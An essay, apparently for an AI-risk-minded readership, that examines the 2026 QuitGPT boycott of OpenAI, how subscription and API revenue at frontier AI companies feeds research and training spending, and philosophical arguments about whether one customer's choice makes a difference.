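Free accounts are the easiest substitute for paid ones. In 2024 McCluskey's readers noted that OpenAI was giving away GPT-4o, which seemed about as strong as the GPT-4 they had been paying for. Free users may cost a company more than they bring in, but they add to its audience and often to its data. In his Guardian column *Quit ChatGPT* (2026), the historian Rutger Bregman tells free users to delete the app too, warning that "your conversations still feed the machine".

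### QuitGPT

QuitGPT made changing provider a mass activity. Qubit's *Politikai okokból hirdettek bojkottot a ChatGPT ellen az USA-ban* (2026) traces the boycott to January and describes its founders as pro-democracy activists, climate experts, technology workers and self-described cyber-libertarians. A video by Scott Galloway, a marketing professor at New York University, inspired the young organisers. He had urged people to cancel ChatGPT because companies respond to the stock market more than to principles.

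The immediate cause of the boycott was a $25 million donation from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Donald Trump. Organisers also objected that US immigration authorities used a recruitment tool built on OpenAI's technology. Futurism quotes the organisers' complaints that ChatGPT harms mental health by flattering users and making them dependent, and that employees had left because of "lies, deception and recklessness" among OpenAI's leaders.

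Recklessness is the complaint on this list closest to the fear of catastrophe, but another grievance may matter more to people who work on AI risk. According to Ethical Consumer's *ChatGPT*, Brockman has also supplied half of the $100 million that a second fund, Leading the Future, uses to keep US states from regulating AI. People who don't care about Trump could still object to this because it makes safety laws harder to pass.

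The campaign got its biggest boost from OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. According to QuitGPT, quoted in Euronews (2026), Anthropic refused on 27 February to allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that kill without human oversight, and OpenAI accepted a deal within hours. Altman said OpenAI's contract contained technical safeguards against abuse. Demonstrators gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters on 3 March, and FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports that widespread scepticism about the safeguards helped the boycott grow.

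In the interview *Raving Against the Machine*, the organisers say they will end the boycott when OpenAI's executives stop donating to Trump and to the technology industry's political funds, and when the company refuses to let anyone use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous lethal weapons. They want proof that OpenAI has complied. They also say their movement is not anti-AI. OpenAI could meet all these demands without slowing its training.

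### What the numbers count

Early in the campaign, Attack of the Fanboy reported more than 17,000 sign-ups on QuitGPT's website. Later in February, Dagens' *'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT* noted that nobody had been able to verify the 700,000 figure. The organisers claimed 2.5 million in March and eventually 4.5 million.

A footnote on QuitGPT's website defines the people who have taken action as those who "shared on social media or joined" on the site, so the totals can include people who shared a post and kept paying OpenAI. Press reports have often mistaken these totals for counts of cancelled subscriptions. A columnist for MediaPost described joining "the 1.5 million who canceled", and the introduction to *Raving Against the Machine* credits the campaign with getting more than four million people to cancel. In the interview itself, the organisers estimate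 that they directly caused about 200,000 cancellations, fewer than one for every 20 people they count.

Even that figure is unverified. If it is right, and everyone who left had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI lost about $48 million a year in revenue. The organisers estimated that the boycott cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares at the time, so they presumably multiplied the lost revenue by about 30, much as Dickens did to estimate how revenue affects a company's valuation.

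Alberto reports in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* that, according to app store data, US removals of ChatGPT's mobile app rose 295% after the Pentagon deal, while downloads fell 13%. The boycott's organisers give a rise of almost 600%, perhaps for a different day or from a different source. Neither figure shows how many people left, because removals can rise by a large percentage and still be few if the usual daily number is small. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription.

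OpenAI's rivals were gaining market share before the campaign began. ChatGPT's share of the US market for chatbot apps fell from 69% in January 2025 to 45% in January 2026, while Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok grew. Alberto considered a much larger boycott, in which ten million users left, 5% of whom had been paying. OpenAI would lose $10 million a month, or $120 million a year, which is about 0.4% of the $30 billion in revenue it hoped for in 2026.

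The campaign probably helped Claude for a while. Claude climbed from 131st place in Apple's US app store at the end of January to first after the Pentagon dispute, and Anthropic reported record sign-ups every day for a week. But Anthropic's refusal was also front-page news, so QuitGPT can't have caused the whole jump. The campaign also explains very little of Anthropic's growth over the whole year. If all 200,000 claimed cancellations had become $20 Claude subscriptions, they would supply less than a tenth of one percent of Anthropic's revenue. Much of the rest comes from businesses and programmers, and Anthropic already had 54% of the coding market when the boycott began.

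Coverage of the QuitGPT boycott seems to have faded since June, when Caswell described it as a youth-led movement and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. By the end of November OpenAI was missing its internal revenue targets, but no evidence connects this to the boycott. Its annualised revenue had still grown to $50 billion, from a little over $20 billion a year earlier.

### Bregman's case and the effective altruists

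Bregman was writing for a much wider public, but a member of the Effective Altruism Forum posted his argument for the QuitGPT campaign there in late February, adding that effective altruists seemed "a bit allergic" to boycotts. Bregman compared the campaign with the Montgomery bus boycott, which targeted one bus company in one city instead of segregation everywhere. He called OpenAI fragile because it was losing market share, spending $3 for every $1 it earned and heading for a $14 billion loss that year, and because its users could switch to an equally good product in ten seconds.

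The member who posted the argument reasoned that even a 5% chance of harming OpenAI or pushing it to reform might justify some effort, and perhaps some money. The member also disclosed that their organisation had received free credits from OpenAI and still used its model in a tool for medical decisions. One of the few commenters pointed out that Anthropic had agreed in December to let the US government use its systems for missile and cyber defence, and was facing an ultimatum to allow every legal military use. When Anthropic refused, the original poster's opinion of it rose sharply.

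The exchange was mostly about which company behaved better towards the Pentagon, and hardly addressed how a successful boycott would affect the risk of catastrophe. If OpenAI lost customers to Anthropic, Google and xAI, several companies of similar strength might race harder than one clear leader would. Alberto welcomes the campaign because it makes the industry more competitive and a monopoly less likely. Someone who thinks competition makes companies cut corners on safety could accept his forecast and see it as a reason not to join.

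Pushing OpenAI to reform is easier to defend than weakening it, because a reform could set a standard for everyone. But the reforms on QuitGPT's list concern donations, surveillance and weapons.

### When boycotts win concessions

In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), the sociologist Brayden King compared American corporations that conceded to boycotts with those that didn't, using boycotts that national newspapers covered between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede if the boycott attracted more media attention or if their sales or reputation had already declined. In later work, King found that a target's share price fell by nearly 1% for each day of national newspaper coverage.

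His results suggest that a boycott can work without reducing sales much, by making managers and investors fear for the company's reputation. They probably overstate the effect of boycotts, because his sample leaves out the many that no national newspaper mentioned. It's also hard to separate a boycott's effect from the effect of the scandal that caused it, since newspapers would have covered some of those scandals anyway.

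OpenAI partly fitted the pattern in early 2026. It received heavy coverage, and its reputation and market share were falling, but its revenue was rising quickly. The organisers count Altman's admission to staff that he had handled the Pentagon deal badly as a success, but it falls far short of their demands. The comparison with the Montgomery bus boycott also needs care, because that boycott lasted more than a year and the city integrated its buses only when a court ruling against segregation took effect.

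Bregman says the best boycotts are narrow and easy. He cites the boycotts of Nestlé in 1977 and Bud Light in 2023, which had clear targets and left people plenty of other products to buy.

Alberto also draws on an experiment that Damon Centola and colleagues published in 2018. Ten groups of 20 people played a game in which members did better by agreeing on a convention. The researchers then added people who had secretly agreed to push for a different one. When these people made up less than a quarter of the group, they changed nothing, but at a quarter the whole group switched. In one trial, a fifth such person made the difference. A quarter of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would be 225 million people, about 90 times the number QuitGPT claimed in March.

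Alberto warns that people may abandon a product more readily than a social norm. A more basic problem with the comparison is that players in the experiment gained by doing what the others did, whereas a person can benefit from Claude even if everyone else uses ChatGPT. The threshold is therefore weak evidence of how many customers have to leave before OpenAI changes its policies.

### From one refuser to many

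A refusal matters more if it spreads. Let *r* be the average number of people each refuser persuades who wouldn't have refused otherwise. The first refuser persuades *r* people, they persuade *r*² more, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the expected total, including the first refuser, is

1 ÷ (1 − *r*).

Bregman asks everyone who leaves ChatGPT to tell at least one other person why. If each tells one person and a tenth of those told also leave, *r* is 0.1 and ten refusals eventually become about eleven. Neel Nanda doubts that a refuser wins more than about five converts, but even that limit is much higher than this example. If his five includes people persuaded indirectly, *r* is about 0.83.

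If each person who joins a boycott recruits more than one other on average, the boycott grows until it runs out of people willing to listen. Nanda conceded in 2023 that such growth might make the argument for refusing to use the models work, but he expected the models to improve and circumstances to change too fast for a slowly growing movement to matter. He also doubted that a mass boycott would decide whether AI products made a profit.

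QuitGPT grew much faster than he expected such movements to, though conversations between friends may have had little to do with it. According to the organisers, one of their first Instagram posts received 20 million views, and the Pentagon dispute brought the next surge. People who join a boycott after hearing about it in the news weren't recruited by an earlier refuser, so we can't estimate *r* from their numbers.

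A reader of McCluskey's post proposed a way to get this kind of publicity with less disruption to safety researchers. A well-known person or organisation would lead a large boycott of OpenAI for a fixed period, perhaps a month, with specific grievances and a plan for recruiting people and reaching the press. Researchers would lose the tool only briefly, and the reader thought the signal would matter far more than the lost revenue. If 100,000 people each withheld $20 for one month, OpenAI would lose only $2 million, about 0.05% of its present monthly revenue.

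The fixed end date is also a weakness, because a company that knows its customers will return in a month can simply wait. QuitGPT avoided this by refusing to stop until OpenAI meets its demands, but supporters of an open-ended boycott can start using the product again without anyone noticing. A short boycott that the organisers threaten to repeat might maintain more pressure, if they could get press coverage again.

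People may also have more effect through their workplace than through their own subscriptions. Another of McCluskey's readers suggested that when a manager is thinking of buying a chatbot for the team, employees could say that OpenAI isn't a great company. At the University of Edinburgh, one QuitGPT supporter gathered 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract with OpenAI worth more than $1 million a year, about as much as 4,200 personal subscriptions. If the university agreed, OpenAI would lose at least $2,000 a year for each signature.

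### Boycotts over AI risk

The clearest call for a boycott over the dangers of AI itself came from Marcus in September, the day after Coxon resigned. He fears pathogens designed with AI, wars started or worsened by AI-generated disinformation, and attacks on critical infrastructure. He turned to a boycott because he had lost faith in the US government, and called it "a last but possibly necessary resort". He does not object to search engines and route planners, which follow instructions predictably, and he would end the boycott once frontier companies could make their systems trustworthy. He answers the objection that China would carry on regardless by saying that it is time to make a deal with China.

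His call is harder to follow than QuitGPT's because people who follow it have no rival chatbot to switch to. Its demand is also harder to meet, since people could argue for years about whether a language model had become trustworthy.

The alarm that month did bring people into activism. srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, citing the Guardian, reports that sign-ups to PauseAI's alliance quadrupled after the news about uncontrolled agents in August and September. PauseAI Global gained 681 volunteers in the week of Coxon's resignation. But joining PauseAI doesn't involve giving up today's chatbots. Coxon asked researchers inside the companies, the group McCluskey had hoped to influence two years earlier, to consider whether to keep their heads down or call for different conditions.

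A boycott over AI risk could make narrower demands than Marcus does. The Future of Life Institute has recommended some that outsiders could check. It wants Anthropic to restore its commitment to pause, and OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its internal safety advisers. Either demand would give a month-long boycott a definite aim. The organisers would still have to tell researchers what to use in the meantime, and the most capable alternatives come from companies that have weakened the same kind of promise.

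## How customers' money reaches the training of larger models

People who boycott a frontier company, or donate to offset paying it, assume that payments help the company train its next model. A payment helps directly if it exceeds the cost of serving the customer. It can also attract investors and encourage rivals, and the customer's conversations may become training data. The usual reply is that frontier companies can raise all the money they want without subscribers, or that they are short of chips, not money.

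The evidence improved in October 2026, when Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must issue before selling shares to the public. OpenAI is still private, and most of its figures come from investor documents that journalists have seen or from unnamed sources.

### What remains of the payment

In the first half of 2026, customers paid Anthropic $16.3 billion, and running Claude for them cost $2.4 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that this left 85 cents of each dollar, or 66 cents after marketing and the fees of companies that resell Claude. A year earlier the figures were 12 cents and 2 cents, so a payment to Anthropic then covered little more than the service itself. Both of the 2026 figures are higher than the 44 cents that PitchBook estimated.

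Anthropic spends most of its computing budget on research. It spent $8.95 billion on computing in those six months, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion of that went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude, and at most $640 million to free users. Epoch AI, which tracks the resources behind AI, has made similar estimates for earlier years, but they are less certain because they rely on press reports.

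| Company and period | Computing to serve users | Computing for training and research | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $1.8 billion | About $5 billion | Epoch AI, from press reports |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $2.7 billion | $4.1 billion | Epoch AI, from press reports |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $2.4 billion for paying customers | At least $5.9 billion | Tom's Hardware, partly estimated from the prospectus |

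No comparable split seems to be public for OpenAI after 2024. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI spent about $34 billion in 2025, including about $19 billion on research and development, and had revenue of about $13 billion. The newspaper cited audited accounts confirmed by unnamed people. The $19 billion presumably includes researchers' pay as well as computing.

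Only part of the money for research goes into training larger models. Epoch AI estimates that about $500 million of OpenAI's $5 billion in research spending in 2024 went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, producing artificial training data and basic research. A company learns how to make its next model from some of those experiments, so counting only the final runs would understate what customers help to fund.

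Anthropic may not divide an extra dollar of revenue the way it divides the average dollar. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, its revenue rose by $15.1 billion and its spending on research computing rose by about $4.7 billion, or 31 cents for each additional dollar of revenue. This doesn't prove that the revenue caused the spending, because the company's access to investors' money grew too. Anthropic also buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its 2026 spending partly reflects the sales it expected in 2025. Even so, 31 cents is probably the best estimate of how much of an extra dollar goes directly to research.

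### Subscribers who use more than they pay for

Much of this revenue comes from businesses. According to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said in November that business customers now supplied more than half of the company's revenue. InterCapital, an investment firm, put the business share at Anthropic at about 85% in mid-2026. Anthropic's prospectus is consistent with a company that relies on large customers. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that more than 1,900 customers each brought in at least $1 million in a year, and that existing customers as a group were spending about nine times as much as a year before.

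OpenAI has far more individual subscribers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI told investors ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, 8.5% of its weekly users. Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026) put the number at about 50 million earlier in the year, perhaps using a narrower definition of subscriber. If businesses supply more than half of OpenAI's $10 billion in quarterly revenue and 100 million individuals supply the rest, those individuals pay an average of less than $17 a month each.

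A researcher who runs coding agents all day could plausibly cost OpenAI more than a flat $20 monthly subscription brings in. Willison's 52 minutes with Codex came to $23.28 at list prices. If serving him cost OpenAI 15% of that, the average share of revenue that Anthropic spends on serving its models, the session cost about $3.50, and the cost of serving a subscriber would pass $20 in the sixth such session of the month. OpenAI's real costs may be quite different.

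In 2024 a LessWrong user mentioned a rumour that OpenAI lost money on some requests, and wondered what this meant for a boycott. Another replied that OpenAI would not serve those requests unless it gained from them, and that a boycotter hoping to cost it money would need to understand its business better than OpenAI does. This reply is convincing about a subscription plan as a whole but less so about each subscriber, because a gym can profit from memberships even if it loses money on the people who come every day.

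A subscriber the company loses money on may still be useful to it. The full $20 counts as revenue when the company shows its growth to investors, and the subscriber may persuade an employer to buy many more accounts. One participant in the 2024 discussion guessed that evidence of growth and willingness to pay was worth more to OpenAI than the money itself. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Michigan Public that OpenAI launched subscriptions to limit demand to what its computers could handle, not to make money.

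### From revenue to investors' money

Companies use revenue to raise capital. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI seeks to accelerate fundraising ahead of Anthropic IPO, sources say*, one unnamed person says OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue would reach $70 billion by the end of the year. Dickens's model assumes that a company's valuation is a fixed multiple of its revenue, and that the capital it raises is a fixed share of its valuation.

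The fundraising of autumn 2026 fits the first ratio better than the second. Anthropic disclosed some of its finances at an investor event in October, and slower monthly growth worried some who saw them. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that some investors cut their valuation of the company from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. Such a large cut shows that the valuation depends on revenue, and more on its growth than its level.

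Anthropic still raised a record sum despite the lower valuation. It priced its shares above the range it first proposed and sold about 19% more than planned, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). After the banks bought additional shares, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had received $91.6 billion from the offering, before fees, and $26 billion more from seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

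OpenAI, by contrast, sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, relaying CNBC, reports that the company raised half that amount at a valuation about 11% lower. The share of its valuation that a company can raise therefore varies a lot with investor sentiment, and subscribers can't assume that each dollar they pay brings in a fixed amount of capital.

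The two companies also draw on many of the same investors. People familiar with OpenAI's funding round told Reuters that some investors saw the round as an attempt to secure money that might otherwise go to Anthropic. To the extent that Anthropic's revenue attracts capital that would otherwise have gone to OpenAI, the total available for frontier models rises by less than Anthropic gains.

### Conversations as training data

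A company can learn from users' conversations which requests its model handles badly. Users also rate answers or choose between two of them, and the company can train the model to produce the kind they prefer. In coding sessions, the company can learn from whether users keep the model's code or throw it away.

Whether a company may train on a customer's data depends on the type of account. Under the policies in force in late 2025, OpenAI trained on conversations from free, Plus and Pro accounts unless the user turned this off in the settings. It did not train on data from its API or business plans unless the customer agreed. Anthropic changed its consumer terms in August 2025 to allow training on chats and coding sessions from its Free, Pro and Max plans. Users could refuse, but the setting was on by default. Anthropic kept data for up to five years if users accepted and normally for 30 days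 if they refused. The change did not apply to its API or business plans. Google could use what developers sent through its free API tier to improve its products.

Companies revise such terms, so the settings are worth rechecking occasionally. OpenAI's policy was that if a user clicked thumbs up or down, it might train on the whole conversation, even if the user had opted out.

Nobody outside the companies seems to have measured how much this data improves a model. About a billion people use ChatGPT each week, so one ordinary user can add very little. A specialist's corrections to a long research task may be worth more because few people can supply them, and safety researchers often use the models for such tasks. But data is the easiest contribution to withhold. Researchers can keep using the models and withhold nearly all their data if they give no ratings and either work through an API or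 opt out. Someone who uses a free consumer account to avoid paying may be giving the company more data than a paying API customer does.

### Demand that rivals can see

Anthropic's sales also affect companies that receive none of the money. Jin of the Wall Street Journal reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that OpenAI has cut the prices of its latest models to catch up with Anthropic among business customers. Meta, one of Anthropic's largest customers, wants to rely on it less and is developing more capable AI of its own.

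Investors react to such sales too. A strong market debut for Anthropic could give other companies the confidence to sell shares. While Anthropic prepared its offering, Meta was planning to raise as much as $95 billion, and Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) notes that DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion. These plans followed a year of extraordinary growth in AI revenue, but the timing doesn't show how much of the money depended on that growth, and Meta has its own reasons to build AI.

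This channel depends on investors and rivals noticing total sales, and they can't see individual subscriptions. A large company's announcement that it has adopted Claude probably matters more than a researcher's $20 subscription.

### Whether the companies are short of money

Most of these channels don't matter if Brendan Long is right that a frontier company sells stock when it needs money. Suppose a company plans to spend $20 billion on research, with $15 billion left from customer revenue and the other $5 billion raised from investors. If customers pay another $1 million, the company sells $1 million less stock and still spends $20 billion. The next model is no bigger, and existing shareholders keep a slightly larger share of the company.

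For this to hold, investors must be willing to supply as much money as the company asks for, on terms its owners accept, and managers must set the research budget without considering how much cash they have. Anthropic now comes close to meeting the first condition. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the prospectus that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion before the share offering. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the shares, sold at $83, ended their first day at $97.17. If Anthropic had sold them at that closing price, it would have received almost $16 billion more. Such a company would be very unlikely to cancel a training run because it lacked one subscriber's $240.

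Anthropic depends heavily on its customers as a group. It has hardly touched its investors' money because revenue covered about 96% of its operating costs in the first half of 2026, leaving an operating loss of $693 million. Investors also put in $117.6 billion largely because revenue had risen fourteenfold in a year. So even if Long is right about his own $20, his argument wouldn't hold if most of Anthropic's customers left.

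Anthropic's plans would also be hard to pay for without that revenue. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing contracts by stated amount will cost an average of $103 billion a year. At the end of October, Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year. It can't easily leave most of these contracts, but from early 2027 it can end one with SpaceXAI, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, on 90 days' notice. If sales disappointed, its managers could therefore cut about $37 billion a year of computing quite quickly, whatever they had decided beforehand.

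OpenAI is a harder case for Long. According to documents that Jin's newspaper saw, its revenue rose about 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion, while its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. The adjusted loss excludes staff pay in shares, which unnamed people put at $2.6 billion for the quarter. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the revenue figure to a person familiar with the matter. If these numbers are right, revenue rose by about $3.3 billion and costs by about $4.1 billion, so OpenAI spent more than the additional revenue.

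The $15 billion that OpenAI raised in November would cover about four months of losses at the third quarter's rate. OpenAI was in no danger of running out of money, because it had also raised $122 billion in March and an operating loss isn't the same as cash spent. But its losses in those two quarters add up to $21 billion, already more than the $14 billion that Bregman cited for the whole year. The unnamed investors whom Reuters interviewed said OpenAI needed capital for its infrastructure commitments and as protection in case its own share offering, planned for 2027, was delayed again. A company in that position can still sell a billion dollars of stock, as Long said, but each further billion is likely to cost its owners more.

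Evidence from other industries also suggests that cash influences investment. In *Cash Flow and Investment* (1997), the economist Owen Lamont studied large American companies that owned oil businesses when the oil price collapsed in 1986. The companies cut investment even in their businesses unrelated to oil. Their managers evidently considered how much cash they had, even though these were established companies that could raise money on the stock market.

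An August 2026 case study of Anthropic, listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier computing. The market turned that autumn, and OpenAI's shortfall suggests that financing now limits some companies more than others. If OpenAI is closer to its financing limit than Anthropic, a dollar of revenue may contribute more to scaling at OpenAI. That would be a reason to move a subscription from OpenAI to Anthropic even for someone who thinks their safety policies are equally good, though OpenAI's unknown serving costs could cancel the difference.

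### When chips are the limit

The supply of chips limits how much training a company can do, however much money it has. Anthropic calls itself "compute-constrained" in the prospectus, with customers wanting more than it can supply. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a May 2026 finding that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, and another that memory had risen to nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components. New memory factories, data centres and power connections take years to build, so in the short run extra money mostly raises prices.

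A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that a 1% rise in the price of chips leads manufacturers to supply η% more of them. If buyers as a whole then spend 1% more, the number of chips they get rises by about

η ÷ (1 + η) %,

and the price rises by the rest. If η is 0.25, because factories are already full, 1% more spending buys only 0.2% more chips. If η is 3, because manufacturers have had time to expand, it buys 0.75% more. The values are invented, but η certainly grows with time. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's shipments of the AI chips it makes for Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Customers had presumably ordered most of those chips long before.

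Even if the world's supply of AI chips is fixed, one company can get more of them by outbidding others. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five best-funded developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest served companies that don't train frontier models. Revenue and investment had allowed OpenAI and Anthropic to increase their computing faster than the world's supply grew. If a subscriber's money helps Anthropic outbid Google for chips, frontier training as a whole may hardly change, but if it helps Anthropic outbid a company that wanted them for advertising, more of the world's chips go to frontier models.

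Money is also scarce among the suppliers. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the companies building its data centres rely on outside lenders, and that Anthropic may get less capacity, or get it later, if those lenders withdraw. Steady revenue for Anthropic makes such loans safer. A customer's payment could therefore help get chips and data centres built even if Anthropic has more cash than it can use.

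### Chips that serve customers cannot train models

Some also argue that customers slow research down when chips are scarce. A chip can't answer questions and train the next model at the same time, so each subscriber takes a little computing away from research. One LessWrong user suggested in 2023 that if enough people paid for ChatGPT, OpenAI would run short of capacity, raise its prices and make research that needs heavy API use too expensive. Those prices would also stop safety experiments.

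The argument assumes that the computing used to serve customers would otherwise go to research. Anthropic runs all its work on one shared pool of chips and doesn't disclose how it divides them. If it reserves a fixed part for research and has more customers than it can serve, a new subscriber mainly takes capacity from other customers. If research gets whatever capacity customers don't use, the subscriber slows it briefly. In the first half of 2026, serving a dollar's worth of Claude took 15 cents of computing, and Anthropic kept 66 cents after that and its other selling costs. So serving a typical customer takes some computing from research this month, but the payment can buy over four times as much later.

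The most likely exception is a very heavy subscriber on a flat fee, since the fee may not cover the cost of the computing they use. But someone who ran agents all night to slow a company down would also add to the demand it shows investors, and might lead it to raise the fee or lower the limits for everyone else.

### Whether product income makes a company more careful

Another argument for paying is that a company with steady sales can take its time. The LessWrong user who worried about capacity in 2023 also imagined OpenAI's executives asking why they should risk billions and a safety disaster on GPT-5 if GPT-4 was already earning plenty. One of Ladish's readers made a similar point about not depending on venture capital.

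Anthropic is now the best test of this idea because it comes closest to covering its costs with product income. It told investors in the prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. But as its revenue grew, it spent about five times as much on research computing as a year earlier. Mowshowitz thinks its core business plan is to get AI to improve its own successors, and says the company claims it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. He concludes that Anthropic will not slow the pace of development on its own.

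OpenAI paused training in August and September while losing billions, so a company doesn't need a profit to pause. Heavy losses may still make a long pause harder, because investors have to cover them for each month without a better model. Product income could help a company pause if its managers already wanted to, but nothing in Anthropic's record suggests that it makes managers want to.

### The sign and size of the effect

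An ordinary subscriber probably contributes to scaling, because the cost of serving them is now a small part of the average payment and the companies have been spending more on research as their sales grow. A heavy user on a flat fee could slightly reduce scaling. Someone paying Anthropic's API prices very likely contributes to it, since the bill rises with the computing used.

A year's $240 subscription brings forward Anthropic's spending on research computing by roughly seven hundredths of a second, if research still takes two-thirds of the company's computing spending, as it did in the first half of the year. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter and that this spending is growing fourfold each year. At that rate, research computing takes about $26 billion a year. The subscription adds about $75 to this, at 31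 cents per dollar, which is an increase of about 3 billionths. With fourfold annual growth, research spending rises by the same fraction in about seven hundredths of a second. The same method gives 14 seconds for a laboratory with a $50,000 API bill.

A high estimate assumes that each dollar of revenue adds $2.70 of new capital, Anthropic's average over its history, and that all of this capital goes to research along with the 66 cents left from the payment. On this estimate, the subscription brings spending forward by about 0.7 seconds and the API bill by two and a half minutes. If Long is right about dilution, the effect is close to zero, and if chips are scarce, some of the money only raises their price. None of these estimates includes the effect on rivals, which could raise or lower the total because a competitor may respond to Anthropic's growth by spending more or may lose the investors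 it needed.

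## Whether one customer can make a difference

Estimates of how much a subscription adds to scaling are so small that many people treat them as zero. Neel Nanda called one user's effect negligible, and Brendan Long expected his $20 to add nothing to research. Moral philosophers have argued for decades about whether such small effects count, mostly using voting, pollution and factory-farmed chicken as examples.

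### Small chances and small effects

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes several mistakes people make when they judge the effects of what they do alongside many other people. One is to ignore very small chances. Suppose each part of a nuclear reactor has a one-in-a-million chance of failing disastrously on any given day, and engineers ignore risks that small. Ten reactors with a thousand such parts each would have a disaster every hundred days on average.

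Another mistake is to ignore very small effects. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, adapts one of Parfit's examples. In a desert, 10,000 people are suffering from thirst, and another 10,000 people each have a pint of water to give. A cart will carry the donated water to the desert, where it will be shared equally, so each pint gives every thirsty person one extra drop, too little to feel. But if everyone with a pint keeps it for that reason, the people in the desert get nothing.

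Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees with Parfit that we shouldn't ignore effects too small to notice, but finds his arguments highly questionable. One of them relies on the claim that a pain can become less bad by an imperceptible amount. This dispute matters less for subscriptions, because a company that receives $240 has $240 more whether or not anyone there notices. It is harder to tell whether the money changes what the company does.

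### The threshold argument

A farm does not hatch fewer chickens each time one person becomes a vegetarian, but Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan have argued that it must cut production at some point as more people stop eating chicken. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson 2018) quotes a passage in which Norcross supposes that each American who eats chicken eats 25 a year, and that the industry cuts production only when 10,000 people stop. One person who stops then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 chickens a year, so the expected number spared is 25 a year, the same number that person used to eat.

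The same reasoning applies to a frontier company. Suppose it buys another $7.5 million of research computing whenever 100,000 more people subscribe. Nearly all new subscribers change nothing, but one in every 100,000 triggers the whole purchase. For a subscriber who has no idea where the count stands, the expected effect is

1/100,000 × $7.5 million = $75.

One customer's expected effect equals the average effect per subscriber, even if the company adds capacity only in large steps. If it adds capacity once for every N customers, each customer has a 1/N chance of triggering an addition big enough for N customers, so the expected addition per customer is enough for one.

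Allan Gibbard gave a more general version of this argument in 1971. The effect of 100,000 customers is the sum of the effects of adding them one at a time. If together they cause $7.5 million of spending, their individual effects must average $75, and if most of those effects are zero, a few must be very large. But a customer can't work out from this how likely they are to be one of those few.

### Buffers and noise

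Budolfson objects that buyers often know enough to be almost sure that sales are nowhere near a threshold. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. Anyone who knows the sales record can see that this month's sales will almost certainly fall about 2,000 or more short of that threshold. The expected effect of buying a shirt is therefore close to zero, even though the threshold argument seems to give each buyer a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 more to be printed.

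Budolfson thinks real supply chains work much the same way. Some meat passes its date in a wholesaler's locker or on a supermarket shelf and goes into dog food, so there is slack at every stage to absorb one more purchase or one fewer. He argues that the slack only has to be reliable, not large, just as a single vote is very unlikely to matter if one candidate has a dependable lead. Noise has a similar effect. If someone turns off the lights at home, the change is lost in the insignificant digits of the power company's total. Many ranchers raise as many cattle as their land and budget allow, so even if one shopper moved the price by a cent, the size of the herd would hardly change.

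He argues that expected consequences can't explain why one person shouldn't make such purchases. He doesn't conclude that they are morally fine, or that they are harmless when millions of people make them.

### What a buyer would have to know

In *Against Inefficacy Objections* (2018), McMullen and Halteman, an economist and a philosopher, accept that the answer depends on how a market works, but they think Budolfson is wrong about meat. Shoppers know that buffers exist, but if a warehouse orders more eggs only when it is nearly empty, the buffer is just a large threshold, and nobody in the shop knows how close the next order is. If a supermarket always throws away the same number of chickens however many it sells, its orders still follow its sales.

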